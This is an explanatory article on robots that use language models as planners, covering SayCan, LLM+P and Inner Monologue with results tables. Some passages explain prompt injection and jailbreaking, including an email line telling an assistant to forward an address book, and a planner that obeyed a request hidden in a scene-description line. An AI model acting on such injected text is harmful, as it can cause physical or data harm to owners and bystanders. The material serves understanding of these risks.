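# Language Models as Robot Planners: How Text Became a Control Channel

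## How robots are usually controlled and where a language model is added

A robot's planner is the component that decides what the robot should do next. For most of the history of robotics, programmers wrote planners by hand. Since 2022, research groups and companies have built robots whose planner is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives an instruction in ordinary language and some description of the scene. Its output can be the name of a skill (a short behaviour the robot can already perform, such as picking up a named object), a short program, or a set of instructions for a second model. Older kinds of software then turn that output into movement.

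Such a robot is attractive because people can ask it for things nobody programmed in advance. But any text that reaches the model may affect what the robot does, including text from people who shouldn't be giving it orders. Both the flexibility and the risk come from the model's position at the top of an otherwise fairly conventional software stack.

### From task program to motor

The university textbook *Modern Robotics* (Lynch and Park, 2017) describes a robot as rigid links connected by joints, with motors that drive the joints and sensors that measure how far each has turned. Most motors act by applying a torque, or turning force, so several layers of software have to convert any task into a stream of torques.

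The top level is the task program, which a person writes for a particular job as a series of steps and conditions, such as "if there is a part on the belt, pick it up" and "if the tray is full, stop". The program passes down either a symbol from a fixed list, such as the name of a routine, or a numerical target. A target for the gripper has six numbers, three for position (in metres) and three for orientation (as angles). Because the motors turn joints, a calculation called inverse kinematics has to find joint angles that would put the gripper at that position and orientation, and there may be several solutions or none.

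The motion planner then searches for a way from the current joint angles to the new ones that avoids collisions and stays within what the joints and motors can do. The result is a path, and adding a time to each point on it makes a trajectory. Following the trajectory is the work of the controller, which reads the sensors and corrects its signals to the motors hundreds to a few thousand times a second. A common type, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, computes the torque τ for a joint as

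τ = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

where e is the desired angle minus the measured one and the three K's are constants that an engineer tunes. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the last damps the motion. The middle term adds up whatever error persists, which matters when the arm has to hold a position against gravity. With the values that Lynch and Park use for a 1 kg link at the horizontal, the spring and damper terms alone would leave the link about 23 degrees too low.

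Numbers also make limits easy to state. ROS, a widely used open-source software framework for robots, can apply separate limits to each joint. An example in its documentation limits one joint to positions between −1 and 1 (radians, for a rotating joint), a velocity of up to 1 and an effort of up to 100. Such a check will catch a command to turn too far or too fast, but it doesn't account for whether the gripper is holding a sponge or a knife.

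### One pick-and-place command on its way down

A task program might include the step "pick up the cube and put it in the tray". *Robotic Manipulation*, Tedrake's (2020) MIT course notes, breaks such a step into gripper positions. The gripper first moves to a "pregrasp" position above the object, so that it doesn't knock the object on the way in. It then descends to the grasp position, closes, carries the object to its destination, opens, and withdraws. This version assumes that the object's position and orientation are known exactly. On a real robot, cameras and recognition software have to supply them, with some error.

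A tutorial for the Genesis robot simulator, *Inverse kinematics and motion planning*, gives figures for the same task. A 4 cm cube rests on the ground with its centre at (0.65, 0.0, 0.02), in metres. In another version of the tutorial, *Inverse Kinematics & Motion Planning*, the program sends the arm's hand to a height of 0.130 m directly above that point, which leaves room for the fingers below. The inverse kinematics routine takes this target and returns a list of joint positions. For the longer approach move, the motion planner takes such a list and returns a smoothed series of waypoints. The controller follows the waypoints in order, and because the arm lags slightly behind its target, the program allows another 100 steps at the end for the arm to reach it. Then the fingers close and the arm lifts.

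The layers below the task program represent the cube only as coordinates. If somebody asks the robot for "something to wipe this up with", no layer can act on the request unless a programmer has foreseen it, written a routine for it and linked the words to that routine. Such requests are common in homes and offices, where roboticists most wanted a more flexible planner.

### Commanding robots in words before 2022

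People have tried to command robots in English for more than fifty years. Winograd (1971) described SHRDLU in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. The program took typed instructions to move toy objects, answered questions about the scene, and asked for clarification when it could not work out a sentence. It did this impressively well in a very small world. A computer simulated both the arm and the table of coloured blocks, according to Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot*.

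Later systems ran on real robots and, for a long time, used hand-built grammars. *Robots That Use Language* (Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field from just before language models arrived in it, gives a toy example. Each command consists of a verb ("grab" or "move"), an article ("the", "a" or "an") and a noun ("block", "ball" or "apple"). The grammar covers eighteen sentences, including the ungrammatical "grab an block", but not "fetch an apple", because "fetch" isn't one of its verbs. From "grab an apple" a parser can build the logical formula ∃x(apple(x) ∧ grab(x)), which means that there is an apple and the robot is grabbing it. The designer then connects apple() to the output of an object detector and grab() to a movement routine. Roboticists use the term "grounding" for connecting words to real objects, places and abilities.

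Many designers extended the word list with existing dictionaries of synonyms. From the 2000s on, researchers also trained parsers on examples to translate English into a formal robot language. One such system turned phrases like "drive until you reach the end of the hallway" into loops in a small control language. Learned parsers worked better than the formal systems with the way untrained people talk, but they came with fewer guarantees. They could usually produce only the symbols that the formal language already contained. In some work described by Tellex and colleagues, however, robots learned new symbols for colours, shapes and objects from their own sensor data.

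Training data was the other obstacle. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Anonymization for Command Understanding in General-Purpose Service Robots* (2019) notes that there was no population of deployed service robots to collect commands from. Without such data, an expert had to write the parsing rules or choose the word features. Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog*, tried to solve this by having the robot ask clarifying questions and learn from the replies. They trained the system with online workers in a virtual setting, then demonstrated it on a physical robot. The system still produced discrete actions from a known set.

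### What a language model does with a prompt

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts answering. For a robot planner, the prompt usually consists of standing instructions from the developer, a description of the scene and the user's request. Newer models also accept images and sound.

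A prompt can also contain worked examples, which is called few-shot prompting. If a prompt gives four numbered steps for "water the plant" and five for "feed the cat", then ends with "make tea", the most likely continuation is a numbered list of steps for making tea. Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so people can give the model a new task by editing the prompt instead of retraining it. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used this method to get a model to match "sea-colored block", a phrase unlikely to appear in a hand-written grammar, to the blue block in a list of four objects.

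Liang and colleagues write that older parsing methods struggled with unseen instructions, while methods that learned directly from language to movement needed large amounts of robot data, which is expensive to collect. Language models offered roboticists a way past both problems because they had already been trained on many descriptions of people doing tasks such as making tea. In *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024) judge that these models make it much easier to translate human language into a formal one, and that the open questions are now which formal language to use and how to connect it to the physical world.

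### Household plans from a language model

An early test of the idea, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, January 2022), gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex models the name of a household chore and asked for a plan. The prompt included one example chore and its plan. The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions, such as "walk" and "open", which combine with the objects in the home to make 47,522 allowed steps.

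The raw plans read well and mostly would not run. A model might write "microwave the chocolate milk", for which the simulator had no matching action or object. Huang and colleagues therefore had the planning model propose several phrasings of the next step only. A second, smaller language model converted each phrase, and each allowed step, into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning), and the software scored every pairing as

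score = C(phrase, allowed step) + β·P(phrase)

Here C is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is high when the meanings are close. P measures how probable the phrase was under the planning model, and β sets the weight of P. The software added the best-scoring allowed step to both the plan and the prompt, so that the model's next step followed from one the simulator could carry out. If no pairing scored high enough, the plan ended there. For the example in the prompt, the software chose a chore similar to the new one, such as "shave" for "apply lotion".

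The team tested plans for 88 chores in seven simulated homes and asked ten people to judge, yes or no, whether each plan would accomplish its chore.

| Source of the plan | Executable in the simulator | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), free text | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, steps matched to allowed ones | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), free text | 18% | 65% |
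| Codex, steps matched to allowed ones | 79% | 55% |
| People | 100% | 70% |

The comparison between GPT-3's 78% and people's 70% somewhat favors the model, because the people had to write their plans within the simulator's restricted vocabulary and the model did not. Correctness dropped after matching for two main reasons. The smaller model was poor at finding a single allowed step for a compound one such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", and some plans stopped too early, partly because the simulator lacked the necessary actions. GPT-3 and Codex are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

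Two limits of the experiment matter more for later work. The planning model received no information about the scene, before or during the plan, so it wrote its steps much as someone who had never seen the house would. The experiment also assumed that a lower layer could carry out a step like "grab cup".

### The model's place in the stack, and four terms

*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, describes the general layout of robots that use a language model as planner. The model breaks a request into steps. A translation module converts the steps into function calls, scripts or simple motor commands, and the hardware carries them out. Sensors send data on the outcome back to the model, which can then revise the plan. The language model has taken over most of the work done by the task program in the conventional stack,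 while in many systems the motion planner and controller below it are largely unchanged.

Some of these robots use models that handle more than text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it might suggest an omelette when given a photograph of an open fridge and asked what there is for dinner. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Given a camera view of a table and the instruction "put the cup in the sink", it produces a series of positions for the arm and gripper. Low-level software normally still has to convert these positions into motor torques.

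Prompt injection and jailbreaking both misuse a model through its input, but different people carry them out. In prompt injection, the model follows text from someone without authority as if it were an instruction. For example, an assistant's owner asks it to summarise the morning's email, one message contains a line telling it to forward the address book to a stranger, and the assistant does so. The owner may never see the line. In a jailbreak, the person giving the orders finds an input that makes the model do what its developers trained it to refuse, as when a user gets a chatbot to explain how to break into a neighbour's car after it has already declined. On a robot, a jailbreak does physical harm only if the model's answer is also a valid command that the robot can execute, as Huang and colleagues note in their security survey.

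## SayCan: choosing the next skill from a fixed list

The language model that planned household tasks in VirtualHome wrote steps that the simulator couldn't run, and it had no information about the scene. SayCan, which Google and the robot maker Everyday Robots published in April 2022, addresses both problems. Its language model scores the skills on a fixed list instead of writing steps freely, and a second score lowers the rank of skills that are unlikely to work from the robot's current position.

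*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) starts with the example of a person telling a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) reports that GPT-3 responded by suggesting a vacuum cleaner, while FLAN, a Google model, apologised for the spill. Neither reply is useful to a robot that has a gripper but no vacuum cleaner.

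### The two scores

SayCan's prompt contains 17 example requests with their plans, followed by the user's instruction and the start of a numbered reply. For every skill on the list, the software uses the language model to compute how probable the skill's description is as the next item, by multiplying the probabilities of the description's tokens. In a text-only simulation, the share of plans that were correct and stopped at the right point rose from 10% with no examples to 64% with one and 88% with all 17.

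Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelled skill name in the list, or "a" instead of "an", could distort the scores, and that mentioning apples too often in the examples distorted the scores for apples.

The other score estimates what the surroundings allow the robot to do, which roboticists call an affordance. SayCan gets it from a value function, a standard tool of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A value function predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. If the reward is 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing, the predicted reward is simply the probability of success. SayCan multiplies the two scores:

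p(progress | i, s, ℓ) ∝ p(success | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", i is the user's instruction, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and ℓ is the text that describes a skill. The term p(ℓ | i) is the language model's score, and p(success | s, ℓ) is the chance that the skill works if the robot tries it now. Their product ranks the skills by how likely each is to move the task forward. The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, and that a successful one makes progress with a probability equal to the language model's score.

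The robot runs the skill with the highest product. The software then adds that skill's description to the prompt as a finished step and scores the list again with a new camera image. This repeats until "done" has the highest product.

In the version Google tested, only the "pick up" skills had a learned value function. Its raw outputs weren't usable as probabilities, so the team set values of 0.2 or below to 0, set values of 0.5 or above to 1, and scaled those in between linearly. The scores for "go to" and "find" depended on distance. The software already had the location of every object, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a stored position. "Put down" always scored 1.0, and "done" always scored 0.1 so that the plan would end if nothing else was feasible.

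### One choice, with made-up numbers

Suppose a user asks for a sponge. The robot is at the table with an empty gripper, and the sponge is on a counter out of view. The numbers below are invented, except the fixed scores for "put down" and "done".

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
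| go to the counter | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| put down the sponge | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The language model gives "pick up the sponge" the highest score, reasonably, since some of the example plans start by picking something up. But there is no sponge in the camera image. The value function returns 0.212 for that skill, which rescales to (0.212 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.04, so "find a sponge" has the highest combined score by a wide margin.

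The robot drives to the counter, and the prompt now ends with "1. find a sponge, 2." With the sponge in view, the value function might return 0.44, which rescales to 0.8. If the language model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.85, the product is 0.68, and the robot picks up the sponge.

The "put down" row shows a gap in the method. The skill has a perfect success score even though an empty gripper can't put anything down. Only the language model's low score keeps SayCan from choosing it.

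### Results in two kitchens

The test robot had wheels, a single arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It worked with 15 objects and five locations, first in a mock kitchen where it had also learned its skills, then in a real office kitchen. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills but used only those that worked reliably and were useful in longer tasks. People had recorded 68,000 demonstrations by remote control, on ten robots over 11 months, to train the movements. The language model was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The team added the PaLM results in an August 2022 revision.

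The team gave the robot 101 instructions. For the plan rate, three people judged whether the chosen skills were right for each instruction. For the execution rate, three people judged whether the robot did what the user had asked. Each result counted as a success if at least two of the three judges said yes.

| Type of instruction | Number | Mock kitchen: plan / execution | Real kitchen: plan / execution | Plan rate without value functions |
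|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% | 73% |
| Unusual nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% / 47% | 60% / 40% | 53% |
| Unusual verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% / 93% | 93% / 73% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% / 87% | 93% / 47% | 93% |
| Different starting states | 11 | 64% / 55% | 64% / 55% | 18% |
| Requests from the public and kitchen users | 15 | 87% / 87% | 73% / 60% | 67% |
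| Long tasks | 15 | 73% / 47% | 73% / 47% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% / 74% | 81% / 60% | 67% |

Each row covers only 11 to 15 instructions, so a single success or failure changes a figure by seven to nine percentage points, and only large differences mean much. One large difference is in the row for different starting states, where the robot might already be holding the can it was supposed to fetch. Value functions raised the number of successful plans there from two to seven out of eleven, as one would expect if they supply information about the scene.

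Across all instructions, adding value functions helped the smaller language model more. Ichter and Hausman report that FLAN rose from 38% to 70% and the larger PaLM from 67% to 84%. PaLM reached 74% without value functions when it wrote its steps freely and software matched them to the nearest skill, much as in the VirtualHome experiment. SayCan's 84% with PaLM was about ten instructions better, out of 101.

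The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the success scores caused the other 35%. The most common error on long tasks was stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects. PaLM also had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", but it did better when it wrote a short explanation before scoring.

Ahn and colleagues regard the skills as the main bottleneck, and the results from the real kitchen support this view. For instructions with the steps spelled out, the plan rate held at 93% there, while execution fell from 87% to 47%. When they added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 trials correctly but completed only a third of them. It also had no direct way to tell the language model that a skill had failed. The follow-up, *Inner Monologue* (2022), reports that SayCan's success rates fell to between 0% and 12.5%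 when people deliberately disturbed the robot.

### A likely plan and a checked plan

The language model scores each step by how well it reads after the previous steps. The value function estimates whether the robot can do that step now. SayCan does not predict the result of the whole sequence or check whether that result is what the user wanted.

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues raised this objection to language-model planning in general, arguing that such plans "may look reasonable to the lay user" and then fail when executed. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Results got worse when they disguised the names of actions and objects, a change that doesn't affect a conventional planning program. They concluded that the models were probably recalling approximate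 plans rather than working them out.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how such a plan goes wrong. GPT-4 had to rearrange five stacked blocks, and each block could have only one other block on top of it. Its second step put block 3 on block 5, and its fourth put block 2 on block 5 as well. Each step sounds fine on its own, but the fourth breaks the rule because block 3 was already on block 5.

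The remedy that Liu and colleagues proposed, also called LLM+P, leaves the planning to a classical planner, a search program that people have used on robots for decades. Such planners read a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), and the work divides as follows:

1. A human expert writes a domain file, once for each kind of task. It lists the actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions) and what each one changes (its effects).
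2. The language model reads the user's request and writes a problem file, which lists the objects, the facts at the start and the goal.
3. The classical planner searches for a sequence in which every action's preconditions hold and the goal is true at the end.
4. The language model turns the result back into English, or the robot carries it out directly.

On 20 block problems, LLM+P found a shortest possible plan for 90%. GPT-4 planning alone, with an example to follow, found one for 15% and a correct plan of any length for 30%. The team also asked a real home robot to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. With GPT-4's plan, the robot delivered the bottle first and went back for the can. With LLM+P's plan, it threw the can away on the way to the pantry, which reduced the travel cost from 31 to 22.

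The guarantee only covers the problem as the file describes it. LLM+P failed all 20 problems in a floor-painting task, often because the file left out which tiles were connected. This kind of omission can at least be detected, because the planner reports that no plan exists. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) feeds such reports back to the model so it can restore the missing fact.

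An invented fact is harder to catch. In one case from *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), the model put an unobserved wine bottle in a cabinet. The planner found a plan, which then failed in the simulator. Errors of meaning used to be very common. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem descriptions looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct.

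Newer models do this much better. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on 90 goals that colleagues had written in everyday language for video-game tests. The models had to translate only the goal, or say that the domain file couldn't express it. They were right 92% to 96% of the time. Their most common mistake was to write a formal goal for a request that had no correct translation. On a robot, this mistake would produce a valid plan for something the user hadn't asked for.

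The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 hard problems already written in PDDL. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the names. Its plans aren't guaranteed to be valid, so Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan with a separate program.

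Combining the two approaches still helps in some settings. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote both PDDL files and revised them with the help of a syntax checker, a classical planner and criticism from a further language model call. This solved 89.6% of 106 problems. The same model solved 74.5% by planning directly and at most 45.3% with either of two earlier methods of writing the files, so revising the files seems to matter more than using the formal language.

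The advice to check plans has therefore held up better than the claim behind it. But a plan checker relies on someone's description of the actions, and a domain file may list any object within reach as one the robot can pick up, even if the robot drops half of them. A value function learned from the robot's own attempts can reflect those failures, so a robot could reasonably use both a plan checker and a value function.

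### What the list limits

Ichter and Hausman consider the fixed list a safety benefit because it restricts the language model to responses that people chose in advance. No instruction, however worded, can make SayCan output a skill that isn't on the list. Designers still use this kind of limit. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model may call only approved skills, with named objects and with settings within fixed ranges. Software rejects anything in the wrong format, and the model never specifies a position or a path for the arm.

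The list doesn't limit how the skills combine. Suppose it has "find", "pick up" and "put down" for each of 15 objects and "go to" for each of five locations. A team could review these 50 skills in an afternoon, but they can form 6.25 million sequences of four, which is too many to review. Most of these sequences are pointless, but some may be harmful even though every skill in them is harmless.

One of the example plans in SayCan's prompt has the robot carry a knife and a banana to a table. If a knife is on the list, the robot can use the same skills to take it to any other listed location, including to the person asking. The value function estimates whether the gripper will get hold of the knife, and the language model's score goes up if the instruction asks for one. Neither score measures whether the result would be dangerous. A chatbot can refuse a request in words, but SayCan's closest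 equivalent is choosing "done", which has a fixed success score of 0.1.

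## Inner Monologue: putting what the robot sees back into the prompt

SayCan doesn't report failed skills to its language model, so a grasp that misses the object still goes into the prompt as a finished step. The language model then assigns a higher probability to whatever step usually comes next, and the robot may drive to the user with nothing to hand over.

In July 2022, a Google team published a remedy that didn't require retraining the language model. The paper's first author, Wenlong Huang, had also led the VirtualHome study, and several team members had worked on SayCan. In their system, Inner Monologue, a person or software describes the result of a step in a few words, and the system adds this description to the planner's prompt before the planner chooses the next step. The name comes from the way people talk themselves through a problem, such as when someone tries a key, notices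 that it doesn't fit and reaches for another, an example given in the paper.

Engineers call a system closed-loop if measurements of the result influence the next command. Inner Monologue does this with text, once per step of a whole task, whereas a PID controller does it with numbers, many times a second, for one joint. *TrySee* (2026), a later paper on robot planning, classifies SayCan as open-loop. That is accurate for SayCan's language model but less so for its value functions, which use a new camera image before every choice.

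### Who or what writes the text

The team built three versions of the system, for a simulated table, a real table and the office kitchen from the SayCan experiments. The sources of the text differed:

| Text added to the prompt | Simulated table | Real table | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the last step worked | Script that reads the simulator's data | Script that uses detected object positions | Trained image models |
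| Which objects are present | Script that reads the simulator's data | Object detector | A person |
| Which sub-goals are complete | Script that reads the simulator's data | Not used | Not used |
| Answers to the planner's questions | Not used | Not used | A person |

Success detection reports whether each skill worked. In the kitchen, an image model compared pictures taken before and after the skill and estimated the probability that the skill had worked. If the probability was too low, the software added "[success: no]" to the prompt. To guard against false reports of success, a second model used the same two pictures to predict which of the robot's skills best explained the change. The software counted the attempt as a success only if this prediction matched the skill the robot had been running.

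The real tabletop experiment used a simpler test, which compared an object's final position with its intended one. The allowed error was 3 cm for 4 cm blocks and 10 cm for objects on plates, where they could roll.

Passive scene description is text that the planner receives without asking for it, usually a list of visible objects. On the real table, the list also included objects that were no longer visible to the camera. In the simulation, the description was more detailed. The language model first wrote down its sub-goals, such as "yellow block in blue bowl", and after every move a script reported which were currently true. This helps if the robot knocks over a tower it has already built, since a success report covers only the latest move. The planner also wrote notes to itself about what was left to do. *ReAct* (2022), published three months later, turned such written thoughts into a general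 method for language models that take actions.

Active scene description starts with a question from the planner. In one version of the kitchen system, the language model ended each step with either "and continue" or "and ask". After "and ask", it wrote a question, a person typed a free-form reply, and both went into the prompt. A model that answers questions about images could have replied instead, but the team used only people.

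People also supplied the kitchen's object lists, because the team wanted to measure the value of accurate information. The team tried two automatic detectors on ten kitchen runs to see how close software could get to this accuracy. ViLD missed 28% of the objects. MDETR missed only 12.5%, but about 60% of the objects it reported weren't there.

### A failed grasp and a retry

The table below follows an invented request through the format of the kitchen prompts. It omits the worked examples that come before the request.

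| Event | Text added to the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes a request | bring me a sponge | User |
| The robot drives to the counter | 1. find a sponge | Planner |
| Someone lists the objects in the camera image | [scene: sponge, apple] | Person |
| The robot tries to grasp the sponge | 2. pick up the sponge | Planner |
| The sponge slips out of the gripper | [success: no] | Success detector |
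| The robot tries again and gets hold of it | 3. pick up the sponge | Planner |
| The robot drives to the user | 4. bring it to you | Planner |
| The robot lets go | 5. put down the sponge | Planner |
| The task ends | 6. done | Planner |

Just before the retry, apart from labels for the user and the robot, the prompt ends like this:

`bring me a sponge 1. find a sponge [scene: sponge, apple] 2. pick up the sponge [success: no] 3.`

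Several worked examples show a failed grasp followed by the same skill again, so after the failure report, a second "pick up the sponge" is a likely continuation. The software has no rule that tells the robot to repeat a failed skill. Without the report, "bring it to you" would probably have scored higher. Object lists change the plan in the same way. In one worked example, the robot goes looking for water, the list shows tea, grapefruit soda and chips, and the next step is to pick up the soda. As in SayCan, the kitchen system also multiplied the language model's scores by the value functions' scores.

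The kitchen software reported only failures, so nothing appears in the prompt after the successful grasp in step 3. A failure the detector missed would leave the same text as a success.

### Results on the tables

The real tabletop robot was an arm with a suction gripper and a camera on its wrist. Its planner was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, much smaller than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM used for planning in the kitchen.

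In one task, the robot had to stack three blocks. Two were already stacked, and the top one hid the other from the camera. A planner given only the two visible blocks could succeed by luck if it put the loose block on the stack, but if it moved the top block onto the loose one, it would stop with a block left over. In the other task, the robot had to sort a mix of toy fruits and bottles from one plate onto two others.

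The arm was normally reliable, so the team added random errors to its movements. The main text of *Inner Monologue* gives their standard deviation as 4 mm, while the appendix gives 1.5 cm for stacking and 0.7 cm for sorting. Because the blocks were only 4 cm, this discrepancy leaves some doubt about how hard the test was. The team ran each method ten times on each task.

| Information the planner received | Stacking | Sorting | Average |
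|---|---|---|---|
| One object list at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Updated object lists | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success reports | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Updated object lists and success reports | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Without updated lists, the plans tended to leave out objects that had been hidden at the start, and without success reports, the robot didn't retry failed moves. With both kinds of text, it completed 18 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 when it looked only once, at the start. The difference is much too large to be due to chance.

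The experiments on the simulated table had more runs, 50 for each of eight tasks, and showed smaller gains. Average success across the tasks was 38% with an object list alone, 43% with success reports added, and 51% with sub-goal reports instead. Sub-goal reports raised the success rate on "put the blocks in their matching bowls" from 56% to 82%. The success rate for stacking all the blocks in a chosen corner or on a chosen side never rose above 6%.

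The simulated experiments also tested CLIPort, a system that goes straight from an instruction to a movement, without a language model to plan the steps. The team trained it on four of the eight tasks, and it failed every run of the other four. On one of its training tasks, putting all the blocks in a named bowl, it succeeded 94% of the time, against 56% for the best version of Inner Monologue. However, it needed an outside signal for when to stop, and its success rate without one was 32%. The language model planner was therefore most useful for tasks outside the training data.

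### Results in the kitchen

The kitchen tests used eight instructions, such as "pick up a snack" and "put a coke in the top drawer". In some runs, people deliberately made a skill fail while the robot was carrying it out. Sometimes it was enough for the robot to try again, and sometimes it had to choose a different skill. The 120 evaluations compared SayCan with two versions of Inner Monologue:

| Type of task | Did people interfere? | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
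|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | No | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Picking up objects | Yes | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Driving and picking up objects | No | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Driving and picking up objects | Yes | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers | No | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Drawers | Yes | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All runs | Some runs | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

These percentages are consistent with about 40 runs per method, with only 4 to 12 runs for each type of task. The increase from 25% to 75% in the disturbed driving tasks, for instance, probably means that successes rose from one in four runs to three in four.

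If those run counts are right, SayCan succeeded in 11 of 18 undisturbed runs in total, and success reports raised that to only 12. In the 21 disturbed runs, they raised the number of successes from 1 to 7. Almost all of their benefit came when somebody interfered, so the overall improvement from 30.8% to 48.7% depends heavily on how many disturbed runs the team included, and a robot that is rarely disturbed would gain less.

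Object lists helped in both conditions. With them, the robot completed 15 of 18 undisturbed runs and 11 of about 25 disturbed ones. But a person wrote those lists, so the robot had human help in reaching the 60.4% success rate. Its best result without that help was 48.7%.

### New orders in the middle of a task

*Inner Monologue* also reports that people could redirect the robot while it was working. In the clearest case, which the paper reproduces in full, a user asked the kitchen robot to throw away a snack from the counter. The robot went there, and the planner asked which snacks were on it. Instead of answering, the user wrote that they now wanted something on the table thrown away. The planner sent the robot to the table and asked about the snacks there. The user then told it to finish the previous task, and it went back to the counter, asked again, got an answer and threw away an apple.

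In another run, someone wrote "please stop" and the planner chose "done", which ended the task. On the simulated table, a user changed the goal in Chinese partway through, and the planner restated the new goal in English and carried it out. However, these abilities worked with varying consistency when the prompt contained no similar examples.

The *Inner Monologue* project page states that "none of these behaviors are shown in the few-shot prompt". This is true of dropping a task and later returning to it, but the prompt's worked examples did include milder changes of mind. In one, a user who has just received a drink also asks for an energy bar. In another, the user asks to keep a lime soda that the robot has already picked up to throw away. The examples therefore showed that a remark in the middle of a plan could change the plan, and the planner extended this pattern to larger changes.

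The model could switch to a new goal because the request, object lists, success reports and replies all reached it as consecutive pieces of one text prompt. Labels such as "Human" and "Scene" were also just words in that prompt, and the software didn't restrict goal changes to text with a particular label. Wherever "I changed my mind" appears in the prompt, the most probable continuation is a plan for the new goal.

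In one Inner Monologue experiment, the planner responded to a request that appeared in a line meant for describing the world. The robot had to put any two blocks into a purple bowl, and the team had made one block too heavy to lift. After the failed attempt, a line labelled "Scene" described the block as too heavy and included the question "What's your new plan?" The planner wrote that it needed a lighter block, chose the blue one and finished the task. Responding to requests in scene descriptions is useful when the text comes from the robot's owner, but it is also the source of the security problem with such planners.

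### Waiting for the current skill to finish

Telling the robot "Please stop" could prevent its next skill but couldn't halt an arm that was already moving, because the planner read new text only when it was choosing a step. Many later systems had the same limit. *VITA-E* (2025) notes that robots with a high-level model directing a low-level one often had to finish the current action before they could process a new instruction.

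More recent designs accept user input while the robot moves. *HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid system with separate modules for conversation, planning and execution, so that a user can redirect or stop the robot during a skill. In 164 simulated service tasks, the system met the standard for both the physical result and the interaction in 84.8% of cases with one vision-language model and 91.5% with another. These rates were 9.8 and 18.9 percentage points higher than the comparison system's. On a real humanoid, HODAgent completed 63.3% of full tasks.

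A language model that rewrites the plan whenever somebody speaks may reorder steps that had nothing to do with the new request, put steps in an order that can't work, or send the robot to the same place twice. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts what the model may change. Its software keeps the existing steps in order and works out where new ones could fit, based on where the robot will be at each point. The language model only checks for conflicts and chooses among those positions in the plan. Each skill is also marked as interruptible immediately, at the next safe point, or not at all.

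On 120 written test cases, CIRRA's decision about how to handle the new request matched the benchmark's answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for a baseline labelled "LLM-direct". CIRRA also interrupted skills at the right moment in every trial on a real humanoid. These results suggest that household robots are now normally expected to handle new orders mid-task, and that a single growing prompt is not enough to do this well.

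### When the text is wrong

A planner that relies on reports about the world will also act on false ones. *Inner Monologue* describes two kinds of success-detection error in its limitations section. If the detector reports a failure that didn't happen, the robot wastes time on another attempt. If it misses a real failure, the planner continues as though the robot were holding an object that is still on the counter. The planner also sometimes ignored accurate reports and proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene.

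Adding text to the prompt can't make up for a skill the robot lacks. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) makes this point about closed-loop planners in general. When a block is too heavy to lift, they can replan only if a lighter one will do. Otherwise, a person has to step in.

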